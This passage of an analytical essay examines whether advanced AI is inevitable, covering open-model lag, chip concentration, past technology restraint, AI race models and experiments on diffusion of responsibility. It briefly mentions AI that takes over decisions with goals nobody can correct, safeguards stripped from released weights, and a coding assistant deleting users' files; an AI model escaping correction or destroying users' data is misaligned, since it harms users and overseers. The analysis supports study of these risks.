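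Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. For hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these figures may understate the true gap because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score in private before they release anything.

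On any of these estimates, if a leading company held back a finished model for a year of tests while its competitors carried on, the public could probably download something comparable before the year was over. The claim that AI can't be stopped is correct for capabilities that are already public, because nobody can reverse their release. AISI points out that once a developer releases weights, people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

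The lag measures how quickly followers reach a level that a leader has already shown to be possible. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly they could develop capabilities that nobody has yet. Followers also get help from the leaders. They can read the leaders' published methods, hire their staff and train their own models on the outputs of the leaders' models, a technique called distillation. If the leaders all stopped, much of this help would stop too, and the followers might progress more slowly.

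Some of Epoch AI's data are consistent with the idea that a developer needs less computation when it follows a leader. OpenAI used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which it released less than six months later. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and Moonshot may have needed less computation because of better methods that it would have found anyway. To the extent that the reduction came from following a leader, Moonshot would have progressed more slowly without one.

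Falling costs are the other main reason to expect AI to spread. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they are still falling almost fivefold a year.

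These are the costs of using an existing model, so they support the claim that a capability will spread once someone has built it, but not the claim that someone will build the next one. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in a comment below their article that investors subsidise AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may not come from better technology.

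### How many would have to agree

Epoch AI's data include recent models from five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai). A manager at one of these companies who wanted the whole group to slow down would have to persuade eight rivals. The problem is smaller for governments, since the United States and China between them have legal power over all nine companies.

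The supply of computing power is even more concentrated. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of what buyers acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 per cent. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable part, and Epoch AI tracked them largely through customs records. China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

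Lovely bases a policy proposal on this concentration. An entrepreneur said that regulating AI would mean controlling "every line of written code", and Lovely replies that this might be true if people could build AGI on a laptop. Because building it takes enormous arrays of specialised chips, governments could order cloud companies to halt any large training run that breaks safety rules. The rules could apply only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run.

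Such a rule would become less effective over time. If the cost of training a given model fell by two-thirds each year, far slower than the fall Roodman and Bye measured in the cost of using one, a $100 million run would cost about $11 million after two years and no longer be covered. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more developers. They would also have to monitor more places, because the sixty or so giant data centres that Liang describes, some still under construction, hold the equivalent of only about 27 per cent of the world's working AI computing power. Moonshot also came within three months of the leaders despite China's small share of the chips. Control over chips could therefore delay the most advanced systems, perhaps by years, but it is a poor way to prevent them permanently.

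### Technologies that people held back

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for the riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

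This pause was easy to keep because the field was small and the people asking for restraint were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. They asked to delay a few kinds of work for a few months, when nobody yet had a product to sell, and a funder could enforce the rules they then agreed on. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. Lovely cites the episode as proof that people can restrain a valuable technology. It does show that they can build one slightly later and more carefully, but nobody at Asilomar was trying to prevent the technology altogether.

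Human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit, is closer to a technology that people have left undeveloped. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2025, Lovely still described He as the only scientist ever to have genetically engineered humans. No one had cloned a human either, though this had been technically possible for over a decade.

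Dozens of countries ban germline editing, but several things made those bans easier to maintain. Many people find the idea repugnant, and the benefit is small because couples who risk passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. No army or large industry wanted the technology. He Jiankui's experiment also shows that a ban can survive a violation. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because people who fear that a single system could cause a catastrophe need a ban that is never broken.

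Restraint did fail with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons, then enlarged its weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. The programme's aims included genetically engineering deadlier germs. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. Lovely lists the ban on biological weapons among the successes of international cooperation but does not mention the Soviet violations.

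The convention provided for no routine inspections, and a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Suspicion also undermined it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, once deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too.

AI has more in common with biological weapons than with germline editing because it promises military advantage, though it also promises enormous profits. It is much harder to hide than biological weapons. If a research organisation can count a country's AI chips from customs records, an inspectorate with legal powers could do better, although finding a data centre is easier than finding out what its owners are training there. These cases give little reason to think that governments could prevent advanced AI for ever, but they suggest that governments could delay it if they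 could check on one another. The recombinant-DNA case also suggests that scientists can agree on safer methods even while they compete.

Countries have also limited nuclear weapons. Lovely notes that they abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes they began, and that the world now has less than a fifth as many warheads as it did at the peak in 1986. Treaties kept the number of nuclear powers small, but they came after the weapon had been built.

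### Why informed people read the history differently

Fisher and Severini trace disagreement about AI's future to differing views of how technology has changed in the past. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and find that the two camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognise it if it did; how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology; and whether innovation speeds up, keeps a steady pace or slows down as the problems get harder. Knowing how current models work does not answer any of these questions.

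The long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis shows how much depends on the last question. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with rapid growth and then a plateau. But he thinks each new technology takes over from the one before and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis, a forecaster whose early research supplied much of the data in one of Kurzweil's books, thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve and that we are somewhere in the middle of it. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so both men can fit their curves to the same history.

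There is little reason to trust either method. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent. Economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years also counts against the belief in acceleration. Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls AGI certain must be certain about all three questions, which requires something closer to faith than to science.

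The study was written in January 2025, and some of the doubts it records are now less convincing, such as the claim that models which learn from people can do little more than imitate them. Since then, AISI has recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, in two models that appeared in April 2026. The weaker claim, that AGI is likely if progress continues, is easier to defend now than it was then. But the study is mostly about whether progress would continue if nobody interfered. Neither a predicted plateau nor an extrapolated exponential curve shows whether people could choose to stop development, for example by passing a law that bans large training runs.

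### How the belief can make itself true

Expecting a race can speed it up, much as fear of a bank run can cause one. Fisher and Severini suggest that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Companies take their rivals' hiring and chip orders as evidence that they were right to hurry. Outside the companies, investors who expect the boom to continue fund it, and legislators who think rules are futile don't pass any.

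Such a belief can have this effect even if it is wrong about the rivals. In 2019 Sam Altman told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Lovely replies that the bomb is a poor example, because the United States built it in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow as saying that without the wartime American project, it is unclear when, or even whether, anyone would have built a bomb. Zelikow's doubt about the timing is easier to accept than his doubt that it would have happened at all, because physicists in several countries saw soon after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 that a bomb might be possible, and some government would probably have tried eventually.

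Lovely also observes that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, existed more than a decade earlier, but nobody knew whether it was worth trying. This overstates the role of belief, since researchers did not publish the design behind GPT-2 until 2017. It is still a fair reply to Altman, because the computing power was affordable for years before anyone trained such a model. Lovely is less convincing in asking why anyone who thought AGI inevitable would bother to persuade others of it, since there are ordinary reasons to do so, such as raising money or warning people to prepare.

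Rapid progress does not by itself show that developers are acting on the belief, since companies might build AGI just as fast for the profits, whatever they expected of one another. One could test this by looking at what developers do when their expectations change. If a company speeds up after a report about a rival and slows down when the report turns out to be false, the expectation was driving it, but if its pace doesn't change, something else was.

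The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, yet the work continued without it. For AI, the clearest test of whether belief in inevitability sustains the race would be a pause that every leading developer could verify. If developers stopped once they could see that their rivals had stopped, the belief would have been sustaining the race, but if they found reasons to continue, it would have been an excuse. Several company leaders called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, which suggests that fear of rivals is part of what keeps them going, though they risk little by calling for one while nobody expects the others to agree.

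## What a belief in inevitability implies for safety effort

Even if several companies will build AGI whatever any one of them does, a developer who cares how AGI turns out must still decide how much to spend on making its own system safe. The value of that spending depends on how much it lowers the total chance of disaster. Certainty that AGI is coming does not make that reduction smaller, and can make it larger.

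*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the chance of disaster into four parts. Transformative AI arrives with probability *p*₁, and then takes over important decisions from people with probability *p*₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability *p*₃. If they don't, they may still go wrong later, and *p*₄ is the probability that nobody can then correct them. The chance of disaster is

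*p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄].

The value of safety work rises in proportion to *p*₁, because *p*₁ multiplies everything else. In one of the paper's illustrations, AI is certain to arrive (*p*₁ = 1), *p*₂ and *p*₃ are 0.3 and *p*₄ is 0.5, which gives a 19.5 per cent chance of disaster. Research that cut *p*₃ to 0.2 would lower this by 1.5 percentage points, to 18 per cent. If AI had an even chance of arriving, the same research would lower the chance of disaster by half as much.

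The formula also gives a reason to do less. If *p*₄ were 1, every system that took over would eventually go wrong, so lowering *p*₃ would achieve nothing. Protection against one route to disaster is worth less when another remains, such as a rival company.

### When the disaster may come from someone else

Suppose a company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that extra spending would cut this to 6 per cent. A rival's system may also independently cause one.

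| Risk from the rival's system | Total risk without the spending | Total risk with it | What the spending is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
| 10% | 19% | 15.4% | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 91% | 90.6% | 0.4 points |

The spending matters only if the rival's system doesn't cause a disaster, so its value is 4 points multiplied by the chance that the rival's system doesn't cause one. One rival as risky as the company barely weakens the case for spending. With eight such rivals, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 43 per cent, and the spending is still worth 1.7 points. The case is weak only if the developer believes that others will very probably cause a disaster whatever it does.

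Economists have studied this problem in other kinds of security. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) start with airlines, where one carrier's baggage checks do less good if a bomb can arrive in a bag transferred from another. They found that the incentive to invest in protection can approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. For a wide range of costs and risks, two outcomes are stable, one where everyone invests and one where nobody does. An airline that expects the others to skip the checks may therefore skip its own, even though all of them would have kept checking if they had expected the others to.

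Care still matters even beside the 90 per cent rival. If the disaster would kill everyone, reducing the risk by 0.4 percentage points saves more than 30 million lives in expectation. But the developer could achieve more by helping to make the rival safer. Cutting the rival's risk from 90 to 86 per cent would lower the total by 3.6 points, nine times as much as the same cut to its own system. A developer this pessimistic about rivals therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety methods and press for rules that bind everyone. Sharing methods also helps beside an ordinary rival. If both companies in the table's second row cut their risk to 6 per cent, the total falls from 19 to 11.6 per cent.

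Sharing repairs matters even more if the systems tend to fail together. In the extreme case, two systems that each have a 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster have the same flaws and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, so the total risk is also 10 per cent. If one company repairs some of the flaws and cuts its own system's risk to 6 per cent, the total stays at 10 per cent because the rival's system still has them. If the rival copies the repairs, the total falls to 6 per cent.

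Great danger may also make people less willing to invest in the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model a world where the risk of extinction, *M*, is the same every year. If the population is constant, people who care about their descendants multiply the value of a benefit *t* years away by (1 − *M*)*ᵗ*. When *M* is 1 per cent, a benefit 20 years away keeps 82 per cent of its value, but when *M* is 10 per cent it keeps only 12 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in preventing it.

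This conclusion depends on the danger returning every year for ever. If the annual risk is *M*, humanity can then expect to last about 1/*M* years, so cutting the risk from 2 to 1 per cent adds about 50 years, while cutting it from 10 to 9 per cent adds about one. But many people who worry about AI expect a single dangerous period. For someone who thinks a disaster can happen only then, and only through one system, cutting the risk by four percentage points is worth the same whether it began at 10 per cent or at 50.

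### When care costs the lead

Safety work may also lose its value if it slows a company down and lets a less careful rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early and influential model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

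Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

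The easiest case to solve is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all *n* teams choose the same *s*, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that event a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

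*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A larger number of teams or more hostility therefore means less safety. A team in a crowded field seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of precautions.

When μ is 1, the weakest possible team could catch up with the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest kept all of its own. The model's formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

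| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model assumes that someone will build AI, yet the risk in these cases ranges from zero to 83 per cent, depending on how the teams behave.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting precautions is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Risk falls as μ, the importance of skill relative to recklessness, rises. Adding teams nearly always makes the race more dangerous, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability.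 In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

If every team cared only about avoiding disaster, *e* would be 0 and all of them would take full precautions, however many there were. The published formulas don't cover the harder case of a developer who doesn't mind who wins but faces a careless rival. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, neither team knows any capabilities, and the rival's safety is fixed at 0.5. If the developer takes full precautions, it wins one race in eight and the total risk of disaster is 43.8 per cent. Its best choice is to lower its safety to 0.83, so that it wins two races in nine and the total risk falls to 42.6 per cent. If it copies the rival, the total risk rises to 50 per cent. A developer who fears losing to a less careful rival can therefore be justified in taking somewhat fewer precautions, but in this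 example doing so reduces the risk by only 1.2 percentage points, and the developer should remain much more careful than its rival.

Armstrong and colleagues presented the model as a simple one that others could refine. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. The team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. No team can stay out of the race, and every precaution slows down the team that takes it.

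### How later models change the result

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. When a small lead barely improves the chance of winning, a state gains little by cutting precautions, so both states are more careful. Luck also changes how knowledge of the other side's capabilities affects safety. In the paper's simulations, making both sides' capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, unless a small lead nearly guarantees a win.

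In one of their historical examples, from the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's precautions matter, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests before either wins. One state's carelessness then reduces the benefit of the other's precautions, even if the careful state is likely to win. This is a milder version of the problem with the 90 per cent rival.

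*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe. That reasoning depends on believing that others will race anyway. More encouragingly, the model implies that rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution.

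Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals respond only partly when one company holds back, so this achieves much less than a rule for all companies. His model follows three companies from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 per cent. If they race but raise safety research from its usual 5 per cent of their computing power to 25 per cent, the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent.

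These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed other inputs. Still, all three companies reach the end with or without a limit, unless a catastrophe stops them, so the difference comes from how they get there.

Researchers disagree about whether a greater shared danger makes anyone more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "fatalistic equilibrium" in which the possibility of catastrophe does not affect any player's decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model in which two companies watch each other and can pause or restart at any time. The danger depends on how far the leading company has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety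 research progresses. The leader can therefore reduce the danger by pausing while safety research catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns in their model, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can last. A belief that rivals will race regardless could do the most damage there, because companies that expected restraint from each other could keep it up. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a company can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. Openness therefore helps in this model, but it often hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams cannot respond to what they learn.

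Companies that have fallen behind may be the most tempted to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, however, the state that is behind holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, if the two states are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. People may be less restrained. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Because they were playing a game rather than running an AI company, the experiment is better evidence that the incentive affects people than of how strongly it affects managers.

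### Safety work that improves the product

In all these race models, safety competes with speed in some way, but some safety work helps a company sell its product. Businesses will not pay for a coding assistant that deletes their files, and a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in safety.

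In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, safety work that pays for itself sets a minimum level of safety. Suppose that precautions up to a safety level of 0.3 pay for themselves and do not slow a team down. Five hostile teams that do not know any team's capability, including their own, would then choose 0.3 instead of 0.2. This lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 70 per cent, but no team has a commercial reason to go above 0.3.

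The objection is much weaker for catastrophes. Customers can notice a faulty assistant and switch to a competitor, but they can't easily tell whether a company has reduced a small chance of a disaster that has never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier companies neglect research into such risks. If so, a belief in inevitability should do little harm to work that customers notice, and any harm should fall mainly on tests for rare disasters and research not tied to a product.

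### What each belief predicts

The arithmetic and the race models give different predictions for the five things people may mean when they call advanced AI inevitable.

| What the developer means | Predicted effect on care | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it at some time | None, or a little more care | Steady or greater support for long-term safety research |
| Someone will build it soon, whatever my company does | Less care where it delays a release, but as much or more where it doesn't | Shorter tests when a rival is close, but no cuts to quick safeguards or to methods that rivals can copy |
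| My own part makes no difference | Less care in decisions that many people share | Fewer objections at release meetings, but little change where one person must sign off |
| It will turn out badly whatever anyone does | Less care everywhere | Cuts even to safeguards that cost no time |
| I have stopped trying | Less care, whatever the person believes | Effort that stays low after the original obstacle has gone |

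The belief that someone will build AI soon has the effect that is hardest to predict, because it gives a company more reason both to do safety work and to avoid delay. Avoiding delay should take priority when a rival is only weeks behind, as it does in company safety rules that loosen when rivals loosen theirs. A company with a year's lead could hold the same belief and still test thoroughly. A researcher could check this by following one company as its lead grows and shrinks, to see whether the length of its tests changes too.

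A belief in inevitability most clearly predicts less care among developers who think things will go badly whatever anyone does. Economists measured a similar fatalism effect during the COVID-19 pandemic. A survey could distinguish these developers from mere pessimists by asking for the chance of catastrophe with and without a particular piece of safety work, then checking whether people who give the same answer both times do less of that work. It would need to record beliefs before decisions, because someone who has already skipped a test may call the outcome inevitable as an excuse.

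It would count against the whole account if developers who believe only that AI will arrive someday were less careful even when being careful took no extra time and no rival was close. They would have no reason to do so under either the arithmetic or the race models, so the explanation would have to come from psychology.

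## Experiments on shared responsibility and being replaceable

In theory, developers who believe their part makes no difference will take less care in decisions they share with many others. Psychologists and economists have tested this idea since the 1960s, mostly on students with small sums at stake. In some experiments, any of several people could prevent a harm, and in others, any of them could cause one. AI developers face both situations, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

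### Witnesses who could help

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students overhear what sounded like a fellow participant having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed nobody else could hear it, while others believed one or four more people were listening out of sight. Those who thought others were listening felt less responsible and took longer to report the emergency. According to *bystander apathy*, a page of an online psychology textbook, 85 per cent of the students who thought they were the only witness responded, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought there were four others. Personality and background mostly did not predict who would help.

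People's tendency to help less when others are present became known as the bystander effect. Darley and Latané attributed it to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible when several people could act. The victim may still be no worse off with more witnesses. If five witnesses each have a 31 per cent chance of responding, independently, the chance that at least one responds is 84 per cent, almost the same as with a lone witness. But witnesses who can see one another don't act independently, and may all hold back.

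*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous, when an attacker was present and when helpers risked injury. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer in which a man became violent and a woman needed help. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

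Evidence from real violence is even more encouraging. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, reports that someone intervened in just over 90 per cent of aggressive public incidents recorded by security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Most witnesses may still have done nothing, since the figure counts every incident in which at least one person intervened.

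One explanation for the difference is that serious danger is hard to mistake for anything else. An engineer who sees an odd test result can't be as sure, and may look at calm colleagues and conclude that nothing is wrong. Most problems at an AI company are therefore probably closer to the case of the small man, at least until a model has done visible damage.

A weaker sense of responsibility doesn't always make people less willing to act. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a 2024 study, gave about 1,560 people in Spain a description of a man abusing his partner. Those who read that there were other witnesses rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower (5.14 instead of 5.45) but were almost as willing to help. The scene was imagined, and people may overstate what they would do in a real one.

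Failing to help differs from doing harm in how individual choices add up. Extra witnesses can make up for each person's reluctance to help, since one helper can save a victim, but when one person can cause a harm, each extra person makes it more likely. Falk and colleagues add that a bystander who decides to help knows the victim will get help, whereas someone who refuses to take part in a harm may find that it happens anyway. Many people also judge causing a harm more severely than allowing one, so one might expect them to resist a group's influence more strongly when they would be doing the damage themselves.

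An engineer who notices a flaw and could report it is in much the same position as a witness. When several companies could build the same dangerous system, their founders are in the position of people who could each cause a harm.

### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues ran an experiment in a concert hall in Bonn with 252 participants, mostly students, who could each cause a harm. Those who decided alone chose between 10 euros and the life of a healthy young mouse. If they took the money, the experimenters gassed the mouse, and if they refused, it lived for about two more years in a comfortable cage. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying this way. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

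Other participants decided in groups of eight, without talking to one another. Each received 10 euros for agreeing and nothing for refusing, whatever the others did. If even one of the eight agreed, all eight mice died.

Of those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent agreed to the killing of mice, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. If the groups had no effect, a difference this large would arise about one time in 25, so this comparison alone is only moderately strong evidence. Every group had at least one person who agreed, so every mouse in the group condition died.

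The number of mice killed is weak evidence of how groups affect morals, mainly because one person's agreement was enough to have the mice killed. If people in groups had agreed at the same rate as people deciding alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or about 0.7 per cent, and nearly all the mice would still have died. People's willingness to agree changed by only 12.6 percentage points.

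Participants in groups also estimated the chance that all seven others had refused. In that case they were pivotal, because their own choice decided whether the mice lived. The higher participants put this chance, the less often they agreed to the killing. The rank correlation was −0.54, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

Falk and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple rule for people who weigh consequences. Let the payment be worth 1, let *c* be how bad the person would feel about the deaths, in the same units, and let *p* be the chance of being pivotal.

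- Agreeing brings the payment and the deaths, so it is worth 1 − *c*.
- Refusing brings no payment, and the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*.

Agreeing is the better choice when 1 − *c* is greater than −(1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to

*c* < 1/*p*.

A person deciding alone knows that their choice determines the outcome, so *p*, the probability of being pivotal, is 1. They accept 10 euros for a mouse's death only if the death matters less to them than 10 euros. Someone in a group who thinks *p* is one in ten accepts even if the deaths matter to them as much as 90 euros. Two people who care equally about mice may therefore choose differently.

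Some people refuse to kill whatever the consequences. Among participants in groups who were certain that their choice would change nothing, 17.9 per cent still refused the money. From everyone's choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9 per cent would have taken the money if each had decided the fate of eight mice alone. They also estimated that the average participant valued avoiding the deaths at about 71 euros. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how moral concern varies between people, but they suggest that most of those who took 10 euros disliked what they were agreeing to.

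The rule also allows expectations to be self-reinforcing. When some people agree, the rest are less likely to be pivotal, so more of them agree too. Falk and colleagues calculated the outcome if everyone's expectations became accurate. In a group of eight, nearly everyone who weighs consequences would agree. In a group of three, the share agreeing could settle at 14 or 86 per cent, depending on what people expected of one another, even if their values were the same, as in a stag hunt.

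Participants gave their estimates after choosing, so they could have taken the money first and then persuaded themselves that it made no difference. Falk and colleagues tested for this in a second experiment, in which participants could take 10 euros or leave 15 euros for a charity that helps children with cancer. They paid 87 uninvolved people to estimate how likely participants in groups were to be pivotal, and these estimates were close to the participants' own. Participants also greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, whereas someone looking for an excuse would underestimate it.

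The charity experiment confirmed the main result more clearly. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took the money, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups of eight where one taker cancelled all eight donations. In an unannounced second round, the share taking the money barely changed among people deciding alone, but rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups, where people had just learned that someone had cancelled the donations.

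Another 240 people chose one after another in groups of eight, and each could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had taken the money, the donation was lost, and only eight of the 153 people who chose after that turned the money down. The first person to choose took the money in 43.3 per cent of groups in the first round and 76.7 per cent in the second. In the first round, these first movers estimated their chance of being pivotal at 31.3 per cent on average. Of the 17 who turned the money down in that round, only two were in groups whose donation reached the charity.

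This version looks most like an AI race, where each company can see what its rivals have released. But in the experiment, later participants could do no further damage after the first taker, whereas a second dangerous model can add to the risk from the first.

### A market in which anyone can be replaced

The mouse experiment changed several things at once, since people in groups shared both the decision and the blame. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of being replaceable. In its markets, five buyers and five sellers traded an imaginary good for real profits, and each trade cancelled a 1.50 euro donation for measles vaccines. A buyer and a seller could share 3.80 euros from the earliest trades but only 0.20 euros from the last, so the later trades did far more harm than good.

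The markets differed in how much each person could trade. When each trader was limited to one or three units, nobody else could make a trade that one trader declined. Any other trader could make it if there was no individual limit.

| Most units one person could trade | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades | Share of all possible trades completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 16% | 75.5% |
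| 3 of 15 | 32% | 78.3% |
| 15 of 15 | 83% | 99.0% |

Only 9 per cent of the traders in the unlimited market were willing to cancel a donation for 0.20 euros when they decided alone. Few of them lacked concern for the charity to begin with, so the market must have changed how they acted on that concern.

To check whether a few unscrupulous traders had made most of the trades, Ziegler and colleagues divided people by how much they had valued the donations at the start. In the unlimited market, 94 per cent of those who cared less and 72 per cent of those who cared more tried to make the last trades. The researchers also formed markets only from people whose concern for the charity was close to average, and told them so. These traders completed 99.8 per cent of the possible trades, so removing the least scrupulous people would have saved almost none of the donations.

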